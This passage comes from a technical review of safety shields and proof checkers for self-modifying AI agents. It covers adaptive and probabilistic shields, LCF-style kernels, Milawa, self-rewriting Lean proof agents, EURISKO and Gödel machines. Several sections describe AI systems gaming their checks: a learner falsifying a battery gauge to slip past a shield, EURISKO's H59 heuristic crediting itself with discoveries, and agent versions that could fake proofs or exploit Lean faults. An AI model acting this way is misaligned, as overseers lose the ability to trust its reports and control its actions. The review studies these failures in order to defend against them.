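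In *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) put unknown quantities into the model and prove safety for every value within certain bounds. For the charger robot, let c be an upper bound on the energy used per step. The safe set is then b ≥ c·d, and a step outward is safe if b ≥ c(d + 2). With c = 2, the robot can go one step from the charger. If measurements show that a step uses at most 1.2 units, the robot can go two steps under the same proof, without recalculating the safe set.

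Their example is a train that must stop before the end of its permitted track. At speed v and braking rate B, it needs a distance of v²/(2B) to stop. At 20 metres per second, that is 400 metres if the guaranteed braking rate is only 0.5 metres per second squared. If measurements raise the guaranteed rate to 0.8, the train needs only 250 metres, so the shield lets it accelerate for longer. As in ModelPlex, the test for each command comes from the proof.

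Measurements contain noise, so each bound has a small probability of being wrong. The designer limits the total probability of error for the whole run, such as to one in a million, and each new bound uses up part of that total. Once it is used up, the bounds are no longer updated. Averaging 100 equally weighted measurements reduces the safety margin for noise to a tenth of the margin needed with one.

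The agent may decide how to weight the measurements, but only without seeing their values. Otherwise it could keep the most favourable ones and get too generous a bound. For the same reason, it can't reuse a measurement in a later control cycle. Under these rules, Feng and colleagues prove that the run stays safe with at least the probability the designer chose.

The proof assumes that the unknown quantities stay constant, apart from variations that the model describes. If the robot establishes c = 1.2 and then changes its motor settings, the bound is wrong and the method has no way to loosen it. The robot would have to start again with c = 2, which is safe only where b ≥ 2d. At distance 2 with 3 units of charge, it could not restart safely. Feng and colleagues restart the measurements when they train an agent across several environments, but they do so at the start of an episode.

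### Repairing an assumption that has failed

Georgescu and colleagues handle models that turn out to be wrong during operation. They write specifications in GR(1), a restricted form of temporal logic that separates what the designer assumes about the environment from what the system must guarantee. A checker compares events with the assumptions. When an assumption fails, the system pauses the agent and weakens the assumptions until they fit what has happened. If no controller can meet the old guarantees under the new assumptions, the system weakens the guarantees too. Finally, it computes a new shield.

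One test uses a mine pump that must run after high water and stay off after methane appears, because pumping then could cause an explosion. The original specification assumes that high water and methane never occur together. After training, the experimenters let them occur together, which made the two rules contradict each other. The repaired specification kept the methane rule and required pumping after high water only when there was no methane.

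A learner with a fixed shield for both guarantees succeeded in every training episode but in none after the change. With the repaired shield, it succeeded in every episode in both phases. Georgescu and colleagues measured success against the repaired guarantees, so the pump may not have met the original specification. A fixed controller computed from the repaired specification also succeeded every time after the change, but the learner's average reward was higher, at −765 compared with −1,018.

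The second test is closer to the charger robot. In the Atari game Seaquest, a submarine must not run out of oxygen, and the experimenters made its oxygen fall twice as fast below a certain level. Again, the fixed shield always failed after the change and the repaired one always succeeded. The repair kept the oxygen rule and removed goals that the submarine could no longer reach safely. Average reward fell from 225 in training to 59 after the change. Two learners that treated safety as a constraint during training also kept enough oxygen, but they earned only about 20.

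Georgescu and colleagues prove that a repair always produces a specification that the system can meet from its current state, but that specification may not keep the original safety requirement. If the charger robot changes its motor settings at the charger, its first step leaves it at distance 1 with 4 units instead of 5. The checker detects the difference, and the new shield sends the robot home. If the change happens at distance 1 with 3 units, the checker also detects it after one step, but the robot is then at distance 2 with 1 unit. It can now meet only a specification that allows it to run out of charge.

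### Adding goals and losing actions

A robot can satisfy the safety specification "never run out of charge away from the charger" by never leaving its charger. In *Follow the STARs*, Anand, Nayak and colleagues (2025) describe shields that also enforce liveness properties, such as "visit the loading bay again and again". Their method computes a strategy template, which is a set of rules about individual actions. The agent may never take some actions, and it may take others only finitely often. If it keeps reaching places where actions from a third group are available, it must keep taking at least one of them.

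The shield enforces the last rule by changing how likely the agent is to pick each action. Suppose that at one junction the robot turns toward the loading bay with probability 0.05 and otherwise drives on. Each time it drives on, the shield adds 0.1 to the weight of turning. After 20 missed turns, the weights are 2.05 for turning and 0.95 for driving on, so the robot turns with probability of about 0.68. The shield also removes any action whose probability drops to a chosen threshold. If the threshold is 0.1, the robot is certain to turn after 85 missed turns. The count restarts once the robot turns.

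Anand and colleagues prove that the agent meets the whole specification if it starts in a state from which that is possible. The designer has to know which states each action can lead to, but not how likely each one is. A user can add goals during a run as long as the agent can still achieve all of them together from its current state. If an action stops working, the shield marks it as forbidden and adjusts the template. In a demonstration, a user places walls and new targets in front of a simulated factory robot as it moves.

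The guarantee covers self-changes that remove an action, for example when the robot switches off a damaged wheel. A new action or a higher cost per step adds moves that are missing from the graph, so the guarantee no longer applies until the designer corrects the graph and computes a new template.

### Accepting a small risk

A shield that guards against every possible gust of wind may forbid almost every action, so a probabilistic shield accepts some risk. The usual kind allows an action if the agent could still keep the risk over the next h steps below a limit by acting as safely as possible afterwards. In Könighofer and colleagues' simulated delivery flight, the wind had a 5% chance of displacing the drone at each step. With shields that had limits of 3% and 5%, the drone learned faster and earned more reward than with no shield or with a shield that allowed no risk.

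But these limits don't cap the total risk. In an example from the review, an agent chooses at each of four steps between a harmless action and one that fails 10% of the time. The limit is also 10%. The shield allows the risky action at every step, because the agent could choose the harmless one from then on. An agent that always takes the risky action fails with probability 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%.

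Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) prove in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* that no shield can guarantee every such limit without interfering with any acceptable policy. An MDP, or Markov decision process, is a model that gives the probability of each result of each action.

In a situation like the one in their proof, a coin toss sends a robot down one of two roads. Each road offers a safe action and a fatal one, and the robot's probability of failure must not exceed 50%. A policy that takes the fatal action on only one road meets this limit, but a policy that takes it on both always fails. When the robot chooses the fatal action on the first road, the shield can't observe what it would have done on the second. A shield that allows the fatal action on both roads therefore lets through a policy that always fails, while a shield that blocks it on either road interferes with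 an acceptable policy.

Heck and colleagues therefore build shields that fix in advance which risks to permit, such as the fatal action on the first road only. One version learns this during operation. It first allows only the safest actions. After each episode, it adds choices that the agent attempted, as long as the enlarged shield stays within the limit.

In a test on a simulated drone, the probability of reaching a bad state was supposed to stay within 20%. Without a shield, it was 24%. A shield that allowed only the safest actions let through 21% of the agent's choices. The new shield, which learned during operation, let through 54% and kept the risk at 16%. A common type of shield that judges each action by how much it adds to the risk blocked nothing, so the risk stayed at 24%. In a larger drone model, however, that simpler shield stayed within the same limit and let through more choices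 than the new one.

The new shield can change only at the end of an episode. Heck and colleagues prove that updating it at every step can let unsafe policies through, even if every version of the shield is safe. In the coin example, whichever road the toss leads to, the shield is updated to allow the fatal action there. Each enlarged shield meets the limit, but the robot fails in every run. A self-modifying system that checks each change separately during a run can exceed its limit in the same way.

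### Estimating the risk from experience

Heck and colleagues assume that the designer knows all the probabilities. Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, assume only that the designer knows which results each action can have. Their program counts the results as the agent learns, estimates a range for each probability, and computes a new shield every 1,000 episodes. The cautious version of the shield uses the worst value in each range, so if the limit is 20%, it blocks an action whose estimated probability of causing an accident is between 10% and 30%.

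More data would narrow the range, but the agent gets no data from blocked actions. So at 5% of steps, it picks at random from all actions, including those the shield forbids, and the shield can't guarantee safety during training. One method of estimating the ranges guarantees that they contain the true values with a probability the designer chooses. The default method in the experiments adapts faster but has no such guarantee.

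The results varied between the five simulated environments. In one, the agent earns more by flying close to a gravity well. After training, 99.2% of the unshielded agent's episodes were unsafe, compared with 3.9% for an agent with the learned shield. The shielded agent's average reward was also lower, at 8.3 instead of 30.4. In an aircraft simulation, the shielded agent was slightly less safe than the unshielded one, with 8.3% of episodes unsafe compared with 7.3%. Brorholt and colleagues suggest that the shield kept the agent on a route it already knew, because unexplored alternatives looked riskier.

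The shield also needs a long enough lookahead. In another environment, one road is safe and the other has a small risk at each of 100 steps. With lookaheads of up to 75 steps, the shield allowed the risky road, and 40.1% of episodes were unsafe. With a lookahead of 100 steps, the agent took the safe road and had no unsafe episodes.

Old data become misleading when the agent changes itself. Suppose the charger robot has recorded 1,000 steps that each used 1 unit of energy, and then changes its motor settings so that every step uses 2. After 100 more steps, a simple count gives only a 9% probability that the next step will use 2 units. Brorholt and colleagues assume that the environment stays the same, which gives them no reason to discard the earlier records.

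### What the learner makes of an override

Changing a shield also disturbs the learner, because it changes the learner's environment. In three of Brorholt and colleagues' environments, the reward dropped after the first shield update and recovered as the policy adjusted. Könighofer and colleagues explain that a learning algorithm that normally settles on a policy will also do so behind a fixed shield, because it can treat the shield as part of its environment.

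Even with a fixed shield, the learner needs a rule for assigning reward when the shield overrides its action. Suppose the robot is at distance 1 with 2 units of charge and chooses to step outward, but a post-shield makes it step back. Könighofer and colleagues recommend crediting the reward to the step back, since that is what the robot did. The robot then learns nothing about its original choice and may make it again.

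Alshiekh and colleagues consider two ways to update the original choice as well. The learner can give it the same reward. Choosing "outward" in this state then becomes another way of stepping back, and the robot has no reason to stop choosing it. Or the learner can record a penalty, so that the robot learns to avoid the choice without ever having to run out of charge.

The penalty can also make the policy worse. In one grid world, agents submitted either a single action or a ranked list of three, from which the shield took the first safe one. Only the agent that submitted a ranked list and received no penalties found the best route.

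With either kind of update, the shield has to stay in place after training. An agent that receives the same reward for its original choice may keep choosing unsafe actions indefinitely, and a penalty doesn't guarantee that the agent will unlearn all of them. A self-change that disconnects the shield could therefore be more dangerous in such an agent than in one that learned to avoid unsafe actions without a shield.

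If a learner can influence what the shield measures, it also matters whether the learner ignores overrides or adapts to them. Suppose the robot earns a reward for each parcel it delivers at distance 2, and it can recalibrate its battery gauge to show 2 units too many. At distance 1 with 2 units, the shield blocks a step outward. A learner that ignores overrides evaluates that step as if the robot would take it, so it gains nothing by recalibrating. A learner that has adapted to the shield has found that the step works only when the gauge shows at least 3, so it has a reason to change the reading. If it does, the robot delivers its parcel with 1 unit left and can't get home.

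Penalizing the robot when the shield overrides it strengthens the incentive to tamper with the battery gauge, because a false reading avoids both the override and the penalty. The gauge is part of the shield's trusted base, so the designer has to keep it out of the robot's control, whichever learning method the robot uses.

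## Changing how a reasoner searches and changing what it accepts as proof

The charger robot can relearn its policy any number of times because its shield doesn't depend on the policy. Designers of theorem provers similarly separate inference rules from inference control. This lets a prover rewrite its search procedure without accepting a false theorem, but changing its inference rules is riskier.

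### A kernel that builds every theorem

Robin Milner wrote a proof checker called LCF at Stanford in 1972. Gordon's *From LCF to HOL* reports that the checker stored every proof in full, so memory limited proof length, and that users couldn't easily add to its fixed set of proof commands.

Milner's next version, Edinburgh LCF, stored only the theorems and let users program new commands. To stop a faulty command from creating a false theorem, Milner made theorems a separate type of data, called thm. A program can create a thm only by calling the kernel, a small piece of code that contains the axioms and inference rules. ML, the programming language Milner designed for this purpose, rejects any program that tries to create one in another way. According to the 1979 manual, quoted in *LCF + Logical Frameworks = Isabelle (25 Years Later)* (Paulson, 2012), "all values of type thm must be theorems",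 however complex the users' procedures are.

LCF stood for "Logic for Computable Functions", but the University of Cambridge's *Publications on LCF and HOL* now uses the name for any prover in which only a small section of code, the kernel, can make inferences. The kernel checks each step as the search makes it, whereas the host in proof-carrying code checks a finished proof.

### A faulty search in a toy kernel

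Suppose the assistant's prover has a kernel with only two rules. A, B and C stand for any statements, ∨ means "or", and ¬ means "not".

| Rule | What it needs | What it builds |
|---|---|---|
| Schema | any statement A | ¬A ∨ A |
| Cut | the theorems A ∨ B and ¬A ∨ C | B ∨ C |

Neither rule leads from true statements to a false one. Schema produces "A is false or A is true", which always holds. With Cut, if A is true, then ¬A is false, so C must be true. If A is false, then B must be true. In both cases B ∨ C holds.

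The prover starts with one theorem, p ∨ q, where p means "Tuesday is free" and q means "Ann gets a message". A search procedure can swap the two halves. It uses Schema to build ¬p ∨ p, then applies Cut to p ∨ q and ¬p ∨ p, which gives q ∨ p.

Now suppose the assistant rewrites its search procedure badly, and the new one sets out to prove q on its own.

| What the new procedure does | What happens |
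|---|---|
| It presents the text "q" as a theorem. | ML rejects the program, because text is not a thm. |
| It applies Cut to p ∨ q and q ∨ p. | The kernel reports an error, because q ∨ p doesn't begin with ¬p. |
| It swaps p ∨ q to q ∨ p, then back again, and so on. | It runs forever and builds only true theorems. |
| It returns q ∨ p and labels it "q". | The program that asked for q compares the theorem with the goal and finds that they differ. |

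No other search procedure can prove q either. On a day when Tuesday is free and Ann gets no message, p ∨ q is true and q is false. The rules derive only true statements from true statements, so no sequence of steps can end in q. This argument doesn't depend on the search procedure, so it applies to every successor that leaves the kernel unchanged.

### What a new search can lose

The kernel guarantees that the prover never accepts a false theorem, which is a safety property. It doesn't guarantee that the prover eventually finds a proof if one exists, which is a liveness property. The old procedure proved q ∨ p in two steps, but a new one may fail, take a year or never stop.

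Because of the halting problem, no advance check can determine for every new search procedure whether it will stop, so a designer needs a monitor that ends the search after a fixed time or when it uses too much memory. With the time limit, a search that would have run forever fails in the ordinary way, without producing a proof.

The system can limit this loss by keeping the old procedure and splitting the running time equally between it and the new one. If the old procedure alone would find a proof in t seconds, the two together find one within about 2t seconds, however bad the new procedure is. With ten procedures, the bound rises to 10t. The new procedure must not be able to change the old one, the timer or the kernel, or use up the memory they need.

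If the assistant must prove each plan safe before running it, a bad search makes it miss some good plans but never allows a Send after a FileRead.

### Lean agents that rewrite their own workflow

Lean is a programming language and theorem prover in which users write their own search procedures, called tactics. Every tactic has to produce a proof for a small kernel to check, so bugs in tactics don't threaten the soundness of the system, as Lean's reference manual explains.

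*Self-Modifying Lean Proof Agents with Verifier-Grounded Benchmark Coevolution* (Li, Wu and colleagues, July 2026) describes a self-modifying agent that uses this separation. The agent asks a language model for proofs and can rewrite its workflow, prompts, tools and the code that produces the next rewrite. A fixed runtime around it runs Lean, computes the scores and manages the test problems. The agent's first version was deliberately simple. It asked for one proof, checked it once and gave up if the check failed.

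Each new version must pass a short test to confirm that it runs and returns its answers in the right format. Passing this test doesn't count as solving anything. The runtime has six safeguards against false successes.

| How a version could fake a success | What the runtime does |
|---|---|
| It reports a theorem as solved without proving it. | It ignores the report and checks the original statement with the returned proof. |
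| It proves a different theorem. | It rejects proofs that contain top-level Lean commands. |
| It marks an unproved intermediate step as solved. | It removes the mark unless Lean verifies the evidence. |
| It edits the runtime or Lean's settings. | It reverts or rejects the change and records it. |
| It interferes with the runtime while running. | It runs the version's code in separate processes on a copy of its files. |
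| It leaves a gap in the proof with a placeholder. | It rejects Lean's two placeholders, "sorry" and "admit". |

#### A benchmark that gets harder

The runtime scored each version on 76 problems. At the start, 27 were easy lemmas written for the study, 46 came from miniF2F (a collection that includes competition problems), and 3 came from PutnamBench, a harder collection. The first version solved 28 of the 76.

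After each generation, if the best version has solved more than 30% of the problems, the runtime replaces up to six problems that every version in that generation solved. Replacements come from the next difficulty level if the best version solves at least 70% of the current level, and otherwise from the same level. New problems count as unsolved, which lowers the best version's success rate and keeps the set from getting harder too quickly.

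To compare scores between generations, the runtime retests the best version on the new set. If that version's score falls from 40% to 32%, for example, the runtime multiplies later scores by a further 1.25. By the end of the run, the product of these factors was 3.17.

#### Results and failed rewrites

Li and colleagues also held out 244 miniF2F problems for a final comparison. The first version solved 12.7% of them, and the best version after 15 generations solved 45.1%. In a second run with a fixed benchmark, the best version solved 32.0%. This comparison somewhat favours the changing benchmark, because they tested nine evolved versions from that run and only two from the fixed-benchmark run. They also did each run only once.

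Progress was uneven. A version from generation 2 solved 38.9% of the held-out problems, but the best scorer of generation 9 solved only 11.9%, fewer than the first version. One version retried each proof 20 to 25 times and solved 3 of the 76 benchmark problems. Another built an index of lemmas by starting a separate process, which the runtime forbids, and the resulting errors crashed nearly every task. The runtime also stopped any attempt that took longer than 1,200 seconds.

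The best version wrote a complete proof, read Lean's error messages and tried again a limited number of times. Successful versions also learned to look up the names of lemmas before using them, because the language model often invented names. Several versions tried to split theorems into smaller lemmas but had trouble combining them into a final proof. Goedel-Architect, a prover with a workflow designed by people, solves 99.2% of the same kind of problem, though with a different language model.

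### When the checker has a fault

These failures reduced the number of solved problems but couldn't make Lean accept a false theorem, provided Lean itself is correct. The runtime rewards every proof that Lean accepts, so a version that happened to exploit a fault in Lean would score higher, and its successors would inherit the exploit.

Several versions came to rely on the native_decide tactic, which compiles a calculation, runs it and adds the answer as an axiom. Lean's developers warn that this enlarges the trusted base. The proof then depends on the compiler and on every library function that has a faster replacement in compiled code. If a replacement gives a different answer from the original, someone can use the mismatch to prove a false statement. The six safeguards don't exclude native_decide, so the compiler was in the trusted base from the start, and the evolved versions used the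 tactic more.

The kernel can have faults too. On 22 July 2026, Lean fixed one that Patrick Hulin had found with help from the language model GPT-5.6 Sol (Lean, 2026). An attacker could exploit it only by running code in the same process as the kernel, and such code already had simpler ways to get a bad proof accepted.

Lean (2026) fixed a more serious fault six days later. Ramana Kumar had used AI to produce a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known statement about sequences of whole numbers, and Lean accepted it. According to an account quoted in skybrian's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, the developers released a fix one hour after receiving a report. The independent checker nanoda didn't have this fault but had a different one, and Kumar showed that one proof could exploit both.

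Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (September 2026) presented a nonsensical proof that every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1 accepted. The fault was outside the kernel, in a function that extracts part of a text. The affected versions include 4.30.0, which Li and colleagues used.

Lean's developers put unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same category as deliberately misleading ones. For high-risk cases, they recommend a tool called comparator. A person writes the theorem in a trusted file, and comparator builds the proposed proof in a sandbox. It then checks the proof outside the sandbox with one or more checkers and confirms that the proof is for the theorem in the trusted file. The method still fails if all the checkers have exploitable faults, as Kumar's example shows.

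### EURISKO: heuristics that could change their own credit

*EURISKO* (Lenat, 1983) describes a program that had no protected kernel. The program worked in fields such as number theory, chip design and a war game with spaceships. It used heuristics, rules of thumb such as "if an operation has often succeeded, try to generalise it". It could apply heuristics to other heuristics, and it gave each one a worth between 0 and 1,000 based on how useful it had been.

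Lenat also stored the program's control loop as data, so that the program could improve it. He reports that the program's changes to its control code "always resulted in bugs". It did better with small, well-described pieces of code, but still often made mistakes. For example, it found that EQ, a fast equality test, often gave the same answer as the slower EQUAL. It then replaced EQUAL with EQ in parts of its own code, and most of these replacements introduced bugs.

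One new heuristic, H59, quickly reached a worth of 999. Lenat watched it run and found that whenever the program made a valuable conjecture, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers. This was hard to prevent, because the heuristics had full access to the program's code and could have changed any safeguard. Lenat finally added a small amount of code that the rest of the program couldn't modify.

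Another heuristic directed the program to delete all machine-made heuristics. By luck, the program deleted that heuristic early on, which solved the problem.

Even so, EURISKO designed the fleets that won a national tournament of the war game in 1981 and 1982. But Lenat reviewed its work after about every 12 hours of machine time, removing heuristics that seemed wrong and rewarding those he liked. He credited himself with 60% of the first win and the program with 40%.

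An LCF kernel only certifies theorems, so it couldn't have measured how useful EURISKO's heuristics were. For that, EURISKO needed a protected record of which heuristic had made each discovery. Li and colleagues' agents can also rewrite the code that rewrites them, but the runtime calculates their scores from the results of Lean's proof checks, so a version can't raise its score by claiming a discovery it didn't make.

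### Adding rules to a proof checker

A system may have a good reason to change its inference rules, because a rule that covers many small steps at once makes proofs shorter. Suppose the assistant considers two new rules for proving that a plan satisfies "no Send after FileRead".

| Proposed rule | Is it correct? |
|---|---|
| If two plans each satisfy the specification, running one after the other also satisfies it. | No. Reading the calendar and writing to Ann are each allowed, but not in that order. |
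| If one plan contains no FileRead and another satisfies the specification, running them in that order also satisfies it. | Yes. No file is open to suspicion when the second plan starts, because the first read none. |

With the incorrect rule, the checker would approve plans that violate the specification, however careful the search was. The assistant should therefore have to prove a rule correct before adding it to the checker. *The reflective Milawa theorem prover is sound* (Davis and Myreen, 2015) describes a prover that enforces this requirement.

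#### The condition for replacing the checker

Milawa's kernel consists of 1,700 lines of the programming language Lisp. The first 800 lines are a simple proof checker, called Level 1. A command named "switch" replaces the current checker with a new one, but only if the user has already proved a statement called the fidelity claim. In simplified form, for a new checker N, it is:

For every x that N accepts, there is a proof p that Level 1 accepts, and p has the same conclusion as x.

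The current checker verifies the proof of this claim. But the claim always compares the new checker with Level 1, so small deviations can't build up along the chain.

The swap from the toy kernel shows how such a proof works, because Schema and Cut are two of Milawa's basic rules. Level 1 needs both to get from A ∨ B to B ∨ A. Level 2 accepts the swap as one step and checks only that the two halves have changed places. To justify this, Davis and Myreen use a function that takes a Level 1 proof of A ∨ B and adds the missing steps. They prove that the result always passes Level 1 and ends in B ∨ A.

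Level 2 has 26 new rules, each with a function of this kind. Together these functions could expand any Level 2 proof into a Level 1 proof, one step at a time. Nobody has to carry out the expansion, because the fidelity claim requires only that the Level 1 proof exists.

#### Eleven levels

The proof of Level 2's fidelity claim uses only Level 1 steps and takes up 1.7 gigabytes. Level 2 then checks the proof for Level 3, and so on up to Level 11, which can apply whole sequences of tactics in a single step. Davis's website, Kookamara, calls the system "self verifying" because the final prover also found the proofs that the earlier checkers verify. It could find them before anyone had shown it to be sound, because the earlier checkers would have rejected a faulty proof.

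Davis and Myreen compared the levels on one theorem about the part of Milawa that evaluates expressions. They measured proof size in conses, the pairs of values that Lisp uses to build its data.

| Level | What it adds | Time to build the proof (seconds) | Size (million conses) | Time to check it (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | basic rules of the logic | failed | failed | failed |
| 2 | simple rules for "or" and "not" | 6,238 | 8,289 | 31,451 |
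| 3 | equality and basic functions | 2,879 | 4,310 | 5,323 |
| 4 | groundwork for lists of alternatives | 2,279 | 1,117 | 2,816 |
| 5 | assumptions used in rewriting | 2,157 | 1,049 | 3,120 |
| 6 | basic splitting into cases | 1,482 | 426 | 2,737 |
| 7 | full splitting into cases | 768 | 222 | 1,874 |
| 8 | records of rewriting steps | 691 | 171 | 1,430 |
| 9 | rewriting without conditions | 167 | 129 | 440 |
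| 10 | rewriting with conditions | 65 | 58 | 457 |
| 11 | all remaining tactics | 8 | 27 | 163 |

The attempt to build a Level 1 proof failed after using more than 25 gigabytes of memory. Checking the proof took almost nine hours at Level 2 and less than three minutes at Level 11, though Levels 5 and 10 each took slightly longer than the level before. The speedup for other theorems is larger or smaller, depending on which steps their proofs use most.

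The complete chain to Level 11 contains 13,563 theorems, and its proof files take up 8.4 gigabytes. Checking them takes five days on the Lisp system that Davis and Myreen verified. A standard Lisp system is about eight times faster, but nobody has proved it correct.

#### Faster proofs but no new theorems

Level 11 can't prove anything that Level 1 couldn't prove in principle. The fidelity claim guarantees that every formula Level 11 accepts has a Level 1 proof, even if that proof is too long for any computer to store. A rule that made new statements provable would violate the claim, so a sound checker would reject it.

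This restriction matters when the assistant installs a calendar tool, because it can't derive what the tool does from the old rules. Someone has to supply a description of the tool's behavior as a new assumption.

Even a definition can make false statements provable. Defining a function by f(x) = f(x) + 1, for example, would contradict the theorem that no number equals itself plus one. Milawa therefore accepts a recursive definition only with a proof that the function always finishes, and this one never does. Gordon describes a similar problem in HOL, a successor of LCF. HOL's early rules for definitions seemed obviously correct, but Mark Saaltink and Roger Jones independently found that they could introduce contradictions, and the rules needed extra conditions.

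A new checker is itself such a function, so it can't run forever, though it may be very slow. It may also be useless. Davis and Myreen point out that a checker that rejects every proof would be safe to install, because the fidelity claim doesn't require a checker to accept anything.

#### From the definition to the running program

The fidelity claim covers the mathematical definition of the new checker, but the kernel runs a compiled program. A compiler bug could make that program accept proofs that the defined checker would reject. Davis and Myreen therefore used another prover, HOL4, to verify the Lisp system down to its machine code. They also proved that Milawa's logic is sound and that its kernel follows that logic.

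The remaining trusted base includes HOL4, the processor model, the hardware and a small unverified program that allocates memory and handles input and output. Milawa doesn't prove its own logic sound. The fidelity claim guarantees only that Level 1 could prove the same theorems, not that they are true, and a reasoner that tried to prove them true within its own logic would run into Löb's theorem.

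## Proving that a self-rewrite is good before making it

Milawa's fidelity claim doesn't require a new checker to be better than the old one. Schmidhuber's *Gödel Machines* (2003) sets a more ambitious condition. A Gödel machine may rewrite any part of its software, including the part that finds and checks proofs, once it has proved that the rewrite will earn more reward than carrying on as before.

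### The Gödel machine as an algorithm

The machine runs for T time steps and receives a reward at each one, which may be zero or negative. Its software has two parts that share the processor. One deals with the environment and can be any ordinary learning program. The other searches for proofs. The machine's utility u is the reward it can expect from now until the end, where r(t) is the reward at step t:

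u = E[r(now) + … + r(T)]

The proof searcher works from six kinds of axioms.

| Axioms about | Example |
|---|---|
| Hardware | Unless a jump is due, the instruction pointer goes up by 1 at each step. |
| Rewards and costs | A certain input adds 3 to the total reward. |
| Environment | The inputs follow one of a given set of probability distributions. |
| Uncertainty and arithmetic | The standard laws of probability hold. |
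| Initial state | Bits 7 to 9 of the memory were 010 at the first step. |
| Utility | The machine's utility is the expected sum of future rewards. |

The axioms about the initial state also describe the software, so the machine can prove statements about what its own program will do. A program can contain a full description of itself without circularity, just as some programs can print their own text.

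The searcher tries out short programs called proof techniques, which write proofs using six instructions. One instruction adds an axiom to the proof, and another applies an inference rule to earlier lines. A third reads part of the memory and adds its contents as a theorem with a time stamp. The other three delete lines to save space, store a candidate rewrite in a variable called switchprog, and check whether the proof has reached its goal. Techniques can write to the proof only through these instructions, so a faulty one can't insert a false step, a protection that LCF's kernel also gives.

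The goal is a target theorem, which compares two futures that differ in a single bit:

u(state at t₁ with switchbit = 1) > u(state at t₁ with switchbit = 0)

If the bit is 1 at time t₁, switchprog takes over; otherwise the current software keeps running and searching. When the check finds a target theorem, it confirms that enough time remains before t₁, sets the bit to 1, waits until t₁ has passed, and starts switchprog, which can then overwrite all of the software. The theorem has to refer to a future time because a theorem about the present would be out of date by the time the machine had checked it and switched.

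### Why waiting for a better rewrite doesn't pay

Schmidhuber's global optimality theorem applies to every rewrite that the Gödel machine makes after proving a target theorem. It establishes that, if the axioms are consistent, making the rewrite is worth more than waiting for the proof searcher to find a different one.

The target theorem compares a rewrite with keeping the current software. Because the current software includes the proof searcher, the value of keeping it includes the value of any better rewrite that the searcher would find later. If waiting were the better choice, the target theorem would be false, and the machine couldn't prove it from true axioms.

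Suppose the assistant is a Gödel machine that earns 1 unit of reward for each request it answers. It has 100 hours left and answers 10 requests an hour. If it keeps searching, after one hour it will find a rewrite that raises this rate to 20.

| Choice now | Expected reward |
|---|---|
| Keep searching | 10 + 99 × 20 = 1,990 |
| Switch to a version that answers 12 an hour but has no proof searcher | 100 × 12 = 1,200 |
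| Switch to a version that answers 12 an hour and finds the same later rewrite at the same time | 12 + 99 × 20 = 1,992 |

A machine that took the first improvement it found might choose the version without a searcher and be stuck at 12 requests an hour. The Gödel machine can't choose that version because the target theorem for it is false. It can switch to the version that keeps the searcher if it finds a proof of the target theorem for that version.

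"Globally optimal" has a limited meaning here. A program that could answer 50 requests an hour wouldn't affect the comparison unless the searcher would find it within the 100 hours.

### True axioms, available proofs and affordable search

The theorem needs more than consistent axioms, because a consistent theory can prove false statements. Ordinary arithmetic, for example, stays consistent even with the added false axiom "arithmetic is contradictory." Similarly, if the assistant's axioms state that calendar invitations carry no text, it might prove that a rewrite is beneficial even though the rewrite leaks private notes through them. Hardware can also fail. Schmidhuber suggests that the most realistic Gödel machine would be probabilistic, with theorems that are true only with a certain probability.

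Even with true axioms, the guarantee covers only expected reward, so a rewrite that passes can still violate a specification such as "no Send after FileRead". Suppose the designer sets a penalty of 1,000 units for a violation. A rewrite that earns 5 extra units but has a 0.1% chance of causing one violation raises expected reward by 5 − 1 = 4 units, so the machine makes it. To ensure that every run satisfies the specification, the designer has to require a separate proof that it holds or add a monitor that the machine can't rewrite.

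The machine also misses every improvement whose benefit it can't prove. By Gödel's incompleteness theorem, some true statements can't be proved from the machine's axioms, and Schmidhuber notes that in some environments no target theorem is ever provable. He isn't troubled by this, because people trying to prove that a rewrite was useful would face the same limits. He also points out that Rice's theorem is about infinite classes of functions, while a real machine deals with a limited number of events.

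Some target theorems are easy to prove. Schmidhuber imagines a machine that starts with AIXI(t,l), a general problem solver designed by Marcus Hutter that has to examine an enormous number of proofs before it first acts. If pressing a lever always brings the highest reward, a short proof shows that the machine should stop preparing and press the lever. The proof only has to show that pressing the lever now has higher utility than continuing to prepare, without calculating either utility.

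Few improvements to an assistant are that simple. A proof that a new prompt will help it answer more requests would need axioms describing the language model and the people who write to it. Nobody has a precise enough description of either.

The remaining difficulty is the time the search takes. Schmidhuber's first searcher gives each proof technique a share of the running time that shrinks with the technique's length. If there are 10 possible instructions, a technique 20 instructions long gets about 1 part in 10²⁰ of the time. If that technique needs one second to write its proof, the search may take around 10²⁰ seconds, or 3 trillion years. Computer scientists still class this as the best possible order of growth, because the factor of 10²⁰ does not grow as the proofs get harder.

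Schmidhuber hopes that an early rewrite will speed up the search, and he asks which useful theorems a designer should supply as axioms at the start. A modern version could also use a language model to suggest proofs, as the Lean agents do. That would speed up the search but wouldn't supply the missing axioms about language models and people.

Limited rewrites are often easier to justify than complete ones. In one of Schmidhuber's examples, the fridge is empty and the shops close in half an hour. The agent has no time to work out the best route, but it may quickly prove that it should change its plans and leave now. It can improve the rest of its policy later.

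### When the machine rewrites its proof searcher

Unlike LCF, a Gödel machine has no permanent kernel. Schmidhuber allows it to change the order in which it searches for proofs, replace its axioms with theorems derived from them, or adopt a new utility function if the change scores as an improvement under the old one. It may delete its proof searcher, for instance if the highest reward comes from repeating one simple action forever.

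A self-rewrite may remove the original check, so the guarantee then depends on the proof that the old software completed before the switch. That proof has to cover everything the successor will do, including its later rewrites. Schmidhuber answers the objection that a later self-change could be destructive by pointing out that his Gödel machine makes the first change only if it has proved that the change is useful, taking all later changes into account.

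How hard it is to prove that a rewrite is good depends on the rewrite. In the table, the version that answers 12 requests an hour finds the same later rewrite at the same time as the current software, so the proof can leave out the later rewrite and compare the two versions over the first hour only.

A rewrite that speeds up the proof search is harder to justify, because finding later rewrites sooner only helps if they are good. If the faster search makes the later rewrite available after half an hour instead of an hour, the assistant earns 5 + 99.5 × 20 = 1,995 units instead of 1,990. But if the later rewrite were a mistake that cut the rate to 2 requests an hour, the assistant would earn 204 units with the faster search and 208 without it.

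The machine could argue that all its later rewrites will be good because it will make them only after proving target theorems. This argument assumes that whatever the machine proves is true, but the machine cannot prove that about itself, according to a theorem Martin Löb published in 1955.

### The Löbian obstacle

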